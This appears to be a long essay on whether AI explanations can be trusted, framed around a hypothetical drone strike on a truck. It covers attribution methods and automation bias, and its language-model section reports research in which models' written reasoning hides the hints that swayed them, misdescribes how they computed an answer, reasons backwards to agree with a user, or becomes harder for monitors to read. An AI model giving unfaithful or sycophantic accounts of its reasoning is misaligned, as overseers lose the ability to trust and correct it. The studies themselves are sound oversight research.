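Suppose the software uses the truck's location as well as its picture, and two cues account for the score. One is the long cylinders on the bed, and the other is the truck's location on a stretch of road where rocket units have operated before. When engineers rerun the software with each cue present or absent, it gives 0.10 with neither cue, 0.30 with the cylinders alone, 0.40 with the location alone and 0.90 with both. The software applies the label at 0.80 or above.

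Saliency maps are the heat maps that engineers lay over a picture. The simplest kind shows the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, which measures how much the score *S* would change if a pixel's brightness *x* increased very slightly. This can differ a lot from how much the score depends on the pixel. Once the cylinders are plain to see, making them slightly brighter may leave the score at 0.90, so the map barely marks them, although removing them would cut the score to 0.40.

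Integrated Gradients is meant to correct this. It starts from a blank image, often a black one, and fades in the real picture in small steps. It averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies the average by the difference between the real pixel and the blank one. The results add up to the difference in score between the picture and the blank image. However, if the blank image is black, a black pipe gets almost no credit, because its pixels hardly differ from the blank ones.

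Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the network. An engineer divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random selections of patches and records the score each time. A program then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few patches. For an input *x*, LIME chooses the explanation

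*ξ*(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*) ].

Here *f* is the original model, *G* is the family of simple models, *L* is the mismatch between *f* and the candidate *g*, and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. The mismatch is

*L* = Σ *π*ₓ(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))², with *π*ₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²),

where *z* is an altered picture, *z*′ lists the patches that remain in it, and *D* is its distance from the original. Pictures close to the original count for more, and the engineer decides how much more by choosing *σ*.

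In the truck example, if all four combinations of cues count equally, the best weighted sum gives the cylinders a weight of 0.35 and the location 0.45. It is wrong by 0.075 for every combination, because a weighted sum cannot represent how the two cues reinforce each other. If *σ* is very small, the weights become 0.50 and 0.60, even though the software and the truck are the same. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful simple sum if the model is far from linear even near the input, and suggest telling users how well the sum fits.

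Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a widely used method called SHAP on them. The credit for feature *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ over *S* ⊆ *F* \ {*i*} of ( |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ) × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. This is a feature's average contribution over every order in which one could add the features. The cylinders add 0.20 if they come first (0.30 − 0.10) and 0.50 if they come second (0.90 − 0.40), so they get 0.35. The location adds 0.30 or 0.60 and gets 0.45. Together they account for the whole rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

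Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain a score by adding up credits, only this division meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the score, an absent feature must get nothing, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The numbers still depend on what somebody decides "absent" means. Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other examples and averages the results. If all those examples came from the suspect road, removing the location would change nothing, so the location would get 0 and the cylinders 0.50. Exact values also take a lot of computation, because 20 patches have more than a million combinations, so programs estimate them from a sample.

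A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. For example, if the truck had carried no cylinders, the score would have been 0.40 and no label would have appeared. It is equally true that the score would have been 0.30 at another location. Anyone with a copy of the software can check such statements by running it on the changed input.

### Two classifiers with the same Shapley values

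The values 0.35 and 0.45 suggest that both cues mattered and that the location mattered somewhat more. They don't show that removing either cue would have reversed the decision. A second classifier could have the same values and behave very differently:

| Cues present | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Cylinders only | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Location only | 0.40 | 0.90 |
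| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Shapley value, cylinders | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Shapley value, location | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The first classifier labels a truck only if both cues are present. The second labels every truck on the suspect road and every truck with long cylinders anywhere, so it would endanger far more drivers. A commander could not tell from the Shapley values alone which classifier the army was using, but the four scores make it obvious.

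Counterfactuals distinguish the two classifiers, but a search for a single decisive cue finds nothing in the second, because removing either cue alone leaves its label unchanged. The same problem arises in legal cases where two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it together.

In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter use an example from Tim Miller to show the problem with single weights. Someone told that a creature has six legs and four wings thinks it is a bee. If it has three wings, she will assume it lost one, but if it has two, she may decide it is a fly. She will think of a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single weight for "wings" can express these judgements. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare simplified models of a network to Newtonian physics, which is useful to engineers who know where it is inaccurate but misleads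 people who don't.

### Maps from a scrambled network

A heat map over the cylinders looks convincing partly because a person would have looked there too. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learnt. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier trained on many labelled photographs, with random numbers. They worked in 17 steps from the output back towards the input, and compared the maps at each step with the originals. If a map shows why the network recognised a bird, it should change greatly once the network can no longer recognise birds.

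In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels before training smaller networks to classify handwritten digits and items of clothing, so the networks could only memorise the answers. The networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training pictures but did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then compared these networks' maps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

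Maps of plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer to mark a broad region. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its pattern of positive and negative credit lost all relation to the original almost as soon as the scrambling began, but people could still make out the bird because the method multiplies its result by the picture. Some maps looked very much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model.

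So a map could outline the cylinders on the truck even if the network had never learnt what a rocket carrier looks like. However, the test can only rule methods out, because a map may change when the network changes and still mark parts of the image that did not cause the decision.

Even a failure may be less conclusive than it seems. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the task. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label, so the right answer was known. The maps marked the right object, and Guided Backpropagation passed the sanity check. But separating two objects in different parts of a picture is easier than telling whether a network reacted to the cylinders on a truck or to the frame that holds them.

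*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies these tests to the kind of software that drew the box around the truck. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image classifier designed to be interpretable patch by patch. When its designers randomised its weights, its maps changed greatly, as they should. This is encouraging for people who want to build the reasons into a model, but it does not fix the maps that engineers compute for an ordinary opaque detector.

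### When the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 had often seen explanation methods disagree about the same prediction. They then compared six methods on four datasets. When they looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest for a network that sorted news by topic, most pairs of methods put the same word in the same position less than a tenth of the time. Another network used seven facts about each criminal defendant to classify them as high-risk or low-risk. For some defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings, so facts near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.

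The methods' highest and lowest agreement were both on pictures. LIME and a version of SHAP shared 95% of their top patches. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture, had a rank correlation of 0.001, about what two random orderings would give.

The agreement between LIME and SHAP is weaker evidence than it looks, because both hide patches of the picture and fit a weighted sum. If that approach is unsuitable, both will be wrong in much the same way. The disagreements do not prove that any method is wrong, since the methods measure different things. For example, changing the cylinders slightly may hardly affect the model's output, even if removing them affects it a great deal.

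Yet the people who use these methods don't seem to choose between them on that basis. When Krishna and colleagues showed researchers and data scientists conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more often. This would make an investigator's job easier, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

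### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem with the two truck classifiers is general. Its main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the credits add up to the difference between the score and the average score over a baseline set of comparison inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the credit for its own effect.

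Imagine an examiner who sees only the credit for one feature and has to judge whether small changes in that feature would alter the score. Her sensitivity is the chance that she detects such an effect when there is one, and her specificity is the chance that she reports no effect when there is none. Both refer to the worst case among the models she might face. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

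The two can therefore never add up to more than 1. Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 on each, which is already the limit. The proof shows that for any amount of credit and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. An explanation can give the cylinders exactly the same credit in two networks, even though longer cylinders raise the score in one and lower it in the other.

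The theorem requires a family of models that includes functions made of straight segments, which ordinary neural networks easily produce, and a baseline that includes inputs outside the immediate neighbourhood. It does not apply if the examiner knows that the model is linear. It also concerns the worst case, so the problem may be less severe in the networks that engineers actually train.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about large patches such as the cylinders.

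Their remedy is to change the input and rerun the model many times. They calculate that for a model with ten features and an output that cannot jump sharply, about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%. The test would produce no false positives and detect more than 90% of real effects. The truck case needs only four runs if only the two cues matter.

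Even in this direct test, engineers have to decide what to put in place of the cylinders. A grey patch on the truck's bed is unlike anything in the training pictures, so the network might react to the patch itself. Engineers would do better to try several realistic replacements, such as an empty bed, a load of logs and a tarpaulin, and see whether the score falls each time.

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, adds a different limit. It claims, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the features are correlated. Suppose that most trucks with long cylinders in the training pictures were also on suspect roads. One training run might produce a network that relies mainly on the cylinders, and another an equally accurate network that relies mainly on the road. To be stable, the ranking must stay the same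 for both networks, but then it is unfaithful to at least one of them. An engineer could avoid this conflict by not ranking the two cues, but the ranking would then be incomplete.

This matters more to a weapons reviewer, who wants to know whether the next version will behave like the last one, than to an investigator, who has to explain only the network that was running at the time of the strike. The investigator can give up stability for an explanation that is faithful to that network.

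Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper by more than forty researchers, go further and call explaining opaque models paradoxical. They argue that if a simple model matched an opaque one completely, the opaque one would no longer be opaque, so any explanation of a truly opaque model must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They propose that experts instead verify a system's predictions against real outcomes. But they assume that a faithful explanation has to be a complete copy of the model. The statement "Without the cylinders the score would have been 0.40" leaves out nearly everything about the network, yet it is true, and anyone with the software can confirm it.

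### Finding faults before anyone is hurt

The best defence of these methods is that engineers have used them to find real mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It correctly sorted 94% of messages it had not seen before. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. The program would have failed on messages from other sources, and its test accuracy did not reveal this.

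A targeting detector could have the same kind of fault. If engineers computed maps for a hundred flagged trucks and found the credit mostly on the road surface, they would have good reason to test the detector on other roads. A rough map is good enough for this, because the test will show whether the map was right, and a wrong map would waste only an afternoon. Even an inexact credit for location could help an operator's superiors avoid counting the road's reputation twice.

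Engineers can also test a method on a detector whose cause they already know. They might train a trial detector on pictures in which every picture of a launcher has a small white mark in one corner, confirm that the score drops sharply when they erase the mark, and check whether the map highlights it. The method deserves little trust if the map doesn't. Passing this test is useful evidence, but the real detector may be harder to explain because it may rely on something subtler, such as a combination of shape and background.

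LIME cannot identify some causes. For example, it cannot explain a program that labels photographs as old-looking by their brownish tint, because the tint covers the whole photograph and hiding patches doesn't remove it.

### Explanations from one side of a dispute

An engineer looking for faults wants an accurate explanation, but an army defending a strike in court may want one that is hard to contest. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on this difference. Its main example is a bank that refuses a loan and must explain the decision to a customer who may sue. The bank has no reason to give an explanation that helps the customer, and a strong reason to give one that nobody can contest.

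Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can usually find an explanation that suits it without lying. It chooses the explanation method, the settings, the comparison data and the model, and each choice can change the answer. On a set of medical data, they trained two different models that agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. On a standard set of credit data with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for every applicant. All of them are true, so the bank could tell an applicant to raise his income and never mention another change that would embarrass the bank. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately make such explanations misleading.

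An outside examiner can find out whether an explanation has anything to do with the decisions only if she can run the model on inputs of her own choosing. Bordt and colleagues point out that once she can do that, she no longer needs the explanation and should test the model directly. If society is unwilling to leave the owner of an opaque model any discretion, they see no alternative to banning such models and using ones that people can read. They admit, however, that nobody had yet studied how well readable models work when the parties are opponents.

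They wrote about decisions on loans, jobs and bail that use data in tables, but their argument seems to apply at least as strongly to a military in court. The army, which holds all the evidence, may face a criminal inquiry as well as a claim for compensation. The manufacturer, which has the expertise to compute an explanation, may want to sell the same detector to other armies. The truck driver's family has no software to run and may not know which cues to ask about.

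Bordt and colleagues go too far in concluding that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its decision. They are right about the division of credit, since 0.35 and 0.45 are no truer than 0.50 and 0.60. But a court can still learn something definite from the four scores, which are facts about the software and would be the same whichever side ran it. A court would therefore do better to refuse the army's heat map and ask for access to the preserved software, so that its own expert could choose the changes and record the scores.

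### Where explanations may move the blame

Even an accurate explanation can change whom people hold responsible. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) start from the idea that we blame people for the reasons they acted on. Software that appears to give reasons may therefore seem blameworthy, which draws attention away from the company that designed it. They cite studies in which people blamed algorithms for harm in medicine, driving and bail decisions. Those studies did not isolate the effect of explanations, so they give the argument some support but do not show that explanations shift blame.

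Lima and colleagues expect blame to shift also to the people the software makes decisions about. A rejected applicant who learns that a higher income would have changed the result may seem to have had control over it, even if he could never have earned more. The equivalent explanation for the truck is that the software would not have flagged it on a different road. This is true, but it makes the dead man's choice of route sound like the cause of his death. He had no way of knowing that the road mattered, and he was entitled to drive on it.

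Their reasoning also applies to operators, though they do not make that claim themselves. The operator who approved the strike would look more culpable if a heat map had been on her screen, because people would assume that it gave her a chance to see the mistake. The IEEE draft called for interfaces that let operators question a system so that the operators could be held culpable. Before a court relies on that argument, it should find out whether the map depended on the network at all, and whether it would have looked different if the cylinders had been rockets.

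## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Anyone can ask a language model why it recommended something and get a fluent answer, whereas a court needs an expert to interpret a heat map. A language model is a neural network that continues a text by predicting one word, or part of a word, at a time. Suppose the army in the truck case adds a language model to its system. The model takes the classifier's label, the truck's location and the intelligence reports as input, and recommends a strike. When the operator asks why, it writes that the vehicle has long cylinders and four axles and is heading for a town. The answer resembles a careful soldier's report, partly because the model was trained on text in which people explain themselves.

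A model can give a fluent explanation for an absurd answer. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, describe a model that received a riddle about a surgeon, explicitly identified as a boy's father, who refuses to operate on the boy because the boy is his son. The model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother and explained that the riddle plays on the assumption that surgeons are male. That explanation is correct for a well-known riddle with slightly different wording.

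### Reasons written before and after the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which engineers call a chain of thought. This reasoning can affect the answer because the model generates each word based on everything written so far. A user can also ask for an explanation after the answer, but this post-hoc explanation cannot have affected the answer. It will usually fit the answer anyway, because the model generates it from text that already includes the answer.

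Reasoning written before the answer isn't necessarily faithful either. The network's calculations may already favour one answer before it writes the first word, and the reasoning may only lead up to that answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes checking whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything the answer needed. The paper treats faithfulness as a separate matter, since clear and complete reasoning could still differ from how the network reached its answer.

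### Planted hints

To test faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned them. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where a hint had changed its answer, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

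Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are mostly public. He used 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs, and the hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, acting as a judge, decided that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and larger models did not do consistently better. A second method searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models. It gave 82.6% overall, and the two methods differed much more on some hints:

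| Hint | Acknowledged, by the single judge | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

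The difference for the professor is large partly because a keyword search counts any mention of him, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on his opinion. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. He attributes this to more explicit hints, a different judge and possible updates to the model. A manufacturer that claims its model discloses its reasons 90% of the time should therefore have to specify which reasons it tested and who decided what counted as disclosure.

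The hint about an earlier conversation matters for targeting because a system may keep its previous assessments. If the model called the truck a probable carrier at 13:50, that could influence its recommendation at 14:02, and Young's figures suggest that this kind of influence is the least likely to appear in the reasoning.

Young also searched for keywords in the reasoning and in the final answer that users normally read. The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases and the final answer in about 28.6%. For one of OpenAI's models, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the information in their answers. A simpler explanation is that nobody asked for it, since users of a quiz-answering program mostly want the answer. Either way, an army that stores only the recommendation and a short justification would lose much of the evidence.

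*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that newer models trained to reason at length mention such cues significantly more often than models without that training.

### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that researchers who use hint tests confuse an incomplete explanation with a false one. No short text can describe everything a network did. In their own hint tests on three small models, the reasoning omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint had changed the answer. When they replaced the whole chain of thought in these cases with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one. The reasoning had helped produce those answers, even though it didn't mention the hint.

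A hint can also shape the stated reasoning without being mentioned in it. In the truck case, the road's reputation might lead the model to describe the cylinders as "launch tubes", and that phrase might then lead it to recommend a strike. The stated reasoning would be part of the real cause, but a reader would not learn from it that the road's reputation had influenced the wording.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question. For one model and the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses would mention the professor was close to 90%. For the other two models it stayed below 50%, and for hints hidden in metadata or in visual marks, extra responses made little difference. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. This is reasonable as a claim about what the models can produce, but it is little help to someone who has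 only one explanation. If each response had a one-in-eight chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would include at least one mention 88% of the time (1 − (7/8)¹⁶ ≈ 0.88), but a single response on file would still omit the professor seven times out of eight.

### When the answer depends on the reasoning

The best argument for trusting a language model's written reasoning is that a long enough sequence of steps must pass through the text, which serves as working memory. Information moves through the network's layers only from first to last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only if the model writes it down and reads it again.

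Suppose the model has to work out when the truck will reach the town, whether a second drone can get there first and how long the operator's clearance lasts. If it can do this only by writing out the steps, those steps are good evidence of how it reached the result. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that some reasoning may still take place outside the text.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens. The researchers gave four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families difficult questions, including diagnosing thyroid disease from patients' symptoms, laboratory values and characteristics. They counted the reasoning as necessary if a model would give the correct diagnosis less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately, which means the reasoning cannot be a justification for an answer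 the model already had. They then removed one fact about the patient, such as sex, and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses for which the reasoning was necessary, and a clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never acknowledged either influence. Using a patient's sex isn't necessarily a mistake, because thyroid disease is more common in women. But a doctor who read the reasoning would not know that the model had used the patient's sex.

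Bürger and colleagues explain how this is possible. A model might need several written steps to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but take the patient's age into account in a single pass through the network, without writing anything about it. They expect written reasoning to become reliable when the factor itself takes many consecutive steps to process, though they have not tested this. For the truck, the text would then be better evidence of how the second drone's arrival time affected the recommendation than of how the road's reputation did, because the reputation could change the recommendation in one step.

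### Tracing the computation inside

Another way to check a model's account is to compare it with the computation that produced its answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a replacement for parts of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. They traced which features affected which others on the way to an answer. Because the replacement is an approximation, they also suppressed the important features in the original network to see whether its answer changed as they had predicted from the trace.

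The model correctly added 36 and 59. One group of its features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another determined from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Schoolchildren learn to add this way, and the model's training text contained many such explanations. The model had learned to add and to explain addition separately, so it described a valid method that it hadn't used. The choice blindness experiments showed that people misreport their reasons too, but nobody could check those reports by looking inside the participants' brains.

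In another test, the model had to find the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5. The user mentioned working it out by hand and getting 4. The trace showed that the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting 0.8 as the cosine. Its written reasoning looked like a calculation that happened to agree with the user. An officer who writes "we think this is a rocket carrier, please confirm" might get reasons worked out backwards in the same way.

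The trace can also support a model's account. In one example, a woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure and pain in her upper abdomen, and the model had to suggest one further symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, then gave pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, as its reason. Its internal features represented pre-eclampsia, although the word did not appear in the question. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem, so the reason it had first given was real.

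Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the network did. The examples they published are ones where the method worked. They also could not explain why the model used the user's hint about the cosine. An investigator using the method might therefore learn something decisive about the truck or nothing at all, and could not know in advance which.

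A narrower tool is a probe, a small program that researchers train to detect one thing in the network's internal numbers. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) used one to detect whether a model had relied on a hint. Programs that read the written reasoning did as well as the probe on mathematics, where a hint can leave a visible mismatch in the working. But some newer models do their intermediate reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Training the monitoring programs on text translations of those numbers closed the gap for mathematics but not for general questions.

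Written reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Fortune (2026) reports that safety experts fear a design Astra reportedly uses will spread to other companies and eventually produce models whose reasoning nobody can read. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that further training can make a model's reasoning more revealing, so the decline isn't inevitable. An army buying such a system could make this training a condition of the contract.

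### Whether a model can report its own state

Asking a model for its reasons would be more useful if it could observe its own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can do this. He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produces in a network. He then told the model that thoughts might be injected into it, and added the pattern while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. The model could not get the correct answer by reading the conversation, because the concept did not appear there.

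Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the models tested, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey added it at the right layer and strength. He calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that other details in the models' answers, such as a remark that the thought felt too intense, may be invented.

Later studies with tighter controls have found similar abilities. *Latent Introspection* (2026) planted a concept during the first part of a conversation and removed it before asking about it, and the models' responses still carried information about which concept it had been. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed a model's internal states without changing the text it read, and the model's reports changed as a result. So some self-reports do depend on what happens inside the network, though the explanation of the addition apparently did not.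 But these experiments do not show that a model can identify which of a dozen facts led to a recommendation, which is much harder to verify than whether it noticed a planted concept.

### Rerunning the recommendation

A language model may respond differently to the same input, unlike the classifier in the truck case, which gives the same score each time it receives the same image. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the program usually picks one at random using those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. Even if the program always takes the most likely word, computers can add the same numbers in a different order when they are busy with other requests, and the resulting rounding difference can change which word is chosen when two are almost equally likely. One different word near the beginning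 can change everything after it. The supplier may also have updated the model since the strike.

To reproduce the original text, investigators would need the software version, the temperature, the starting number for the random draws and the complete input, including earlier conversations. An exact match would help confirm that the record is authentic, but it would not explain the recommendation. Investigators would have to change the input and run the model many times to explain it.

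Suppose they run it 1,000 times with the truck's location and 1,000 times without it. (These results are invented.)

| Input | Runs recommending a strike | Of those, runs whose reasoning mentions the location |
|---|---|---|
| With the location | 600 | 30 |
| Without the location | 450 | – |

Bürger and colleagues give a formula for this situation. If *p*₁ is the share of runs that recommend a strike with the location and *p*₀ the share without it, then the location influenced at least

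*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

of the recommendations made with it. Here that is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. The reasoning mentions the location in only 5% of those recommendations, so it discloses at most a fifth of the influence. With 20 runs of each kind, the same percentages would mean 12 recommendations against 9, which could easily be chance.

The result applies to the runs as a group, and Bürger and colleagues stress that such a test cannot show whether the factor influenced any particular response. A court would learn that the location influenced at least a quarter of such recommendations, but not whether it influenced the one that led to the driver's death. If removing the location instead cut the recommendations from 600 to 200, *R* would be two-thirds, and a civil court could conclude that the location had probably played a part in the fatal recommendation.

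Engineers can also test the written reasoning by deleting the sentence about the cylinders, or replacing the whole text with dots, and having the model finish from there. If the recommendation changes, it depended on what they removed. If it stays the same, the removed text could still have mattered in the original run, because the model may have reached the same answer in a different way during the test.

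### What a court could use

As with a soldier's report, a court can check the model's written reasons against the stored frames, even if nobody can show that those reasons reflect how the model reached its decision. If the operator had a sentence on her screen saying that the cylinders might be pipes, she was warned. Omissions are much weaker evidence, because the road may have affected the decision even if it doesn't appear in the written reasons.

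A faithful account of a system's reasons can also be wrong about the world. Stadelmann and colleagues imagine a system that ranks a site as a likely target because it resembles hostile sites in older data, although civilians have since begun using such sites for their own supplies.

An explanation the army requests after the strike deserves the least weight, because the answers vary and the army can ask repeatedly and submit the one it prefers. If one answer in eight leaves out the road's reputation, 16 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one that does. A court should therefore ask for the reasoning the system stored before the strike and every explanation anyone requested afterwards.

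## Why supervisors accept a machine's recommendation

The strike on the truck went ahead because a person approved it. Armies and hospitals rely on human supervisors to stop a machine's mistakes, but since the early 1990s researchers have repeatedly found that people let many of these mistakes through. Researchers agree much less about why, and most of their evidence comes from simulators and test cases.

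### From label to approval

The operator saw the software's label before she studied the picture, so from 14:02:10 she was looking at a suspected rocket carrier. People in that position tend to look for evidence that confirms the suspicion, and the long cylinders did. Nothing on the screen prompted her to look for signs of a pipe lorry. If she noticed that no launch rail was visible, she could put that down to the dust. Approving the strike probably felt like her own decision, because she had looked at the picture and could have refused.

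In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns for limits on armed robots, explains this sequence by the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Sharkey says automatic thinking starts first. It suppresses doubt, builds a story from fragments, favours whatever someone has just suggested and ignores missing evidence. An observer who expects fighters may see people loading muckrakes onto a truck and think they are loading rifles. A man firing a rifle may look hostile until someone looks around and sees the wolf among his goats. Sharkey takes these ideas from general psychology, and the examples are imagined.

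Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. The operator made a commission error by following a wrong recommendation. If she had ignored a real launcher because it had no label, even though its rail was in plain view, she would have made an omission error. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues trace both to people using the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement" for looking and thinking carefully themselves.

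Complacency, a slightly different problem, means monitoring a machine poorly because it has been working well. It can set in even when the machine has recommended nothing. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had tested the company's Autopilot driving system in 2016. He wrote that he got so comfortable that he drove past his exits while busy with emails and calls. Complacency mostly leads to omission errors, since a commission error involves following the machine's advice.

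*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, which is close to complacency, people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, they know about the contrary evidence and follow the machine anyway. Giving operators more time might help with weak bias but would do little about strong bias.

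Both definitions of bias require that contrary evidence was available, so it is doubtful that the operator in the truck case was biased. The depot report never reached her screen. The second drone was four minutes away, but the truck was a minute from the town. She could have checked the picture more carefully, but it showed long cylinders through dust. An investigator who attributed the driver's death to automation bias would be blaming her for a failure that mostly happened before the label appeared.

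### Simulated cockpits

In a 1992 experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, pilots in a simulator had to deal with an engine fire. An automated checklist recommended shutting down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of the pilots using it did so, although other instruments contradicted the recommendation. Only 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment in 1999, and Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce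 6 of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on 6 others. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
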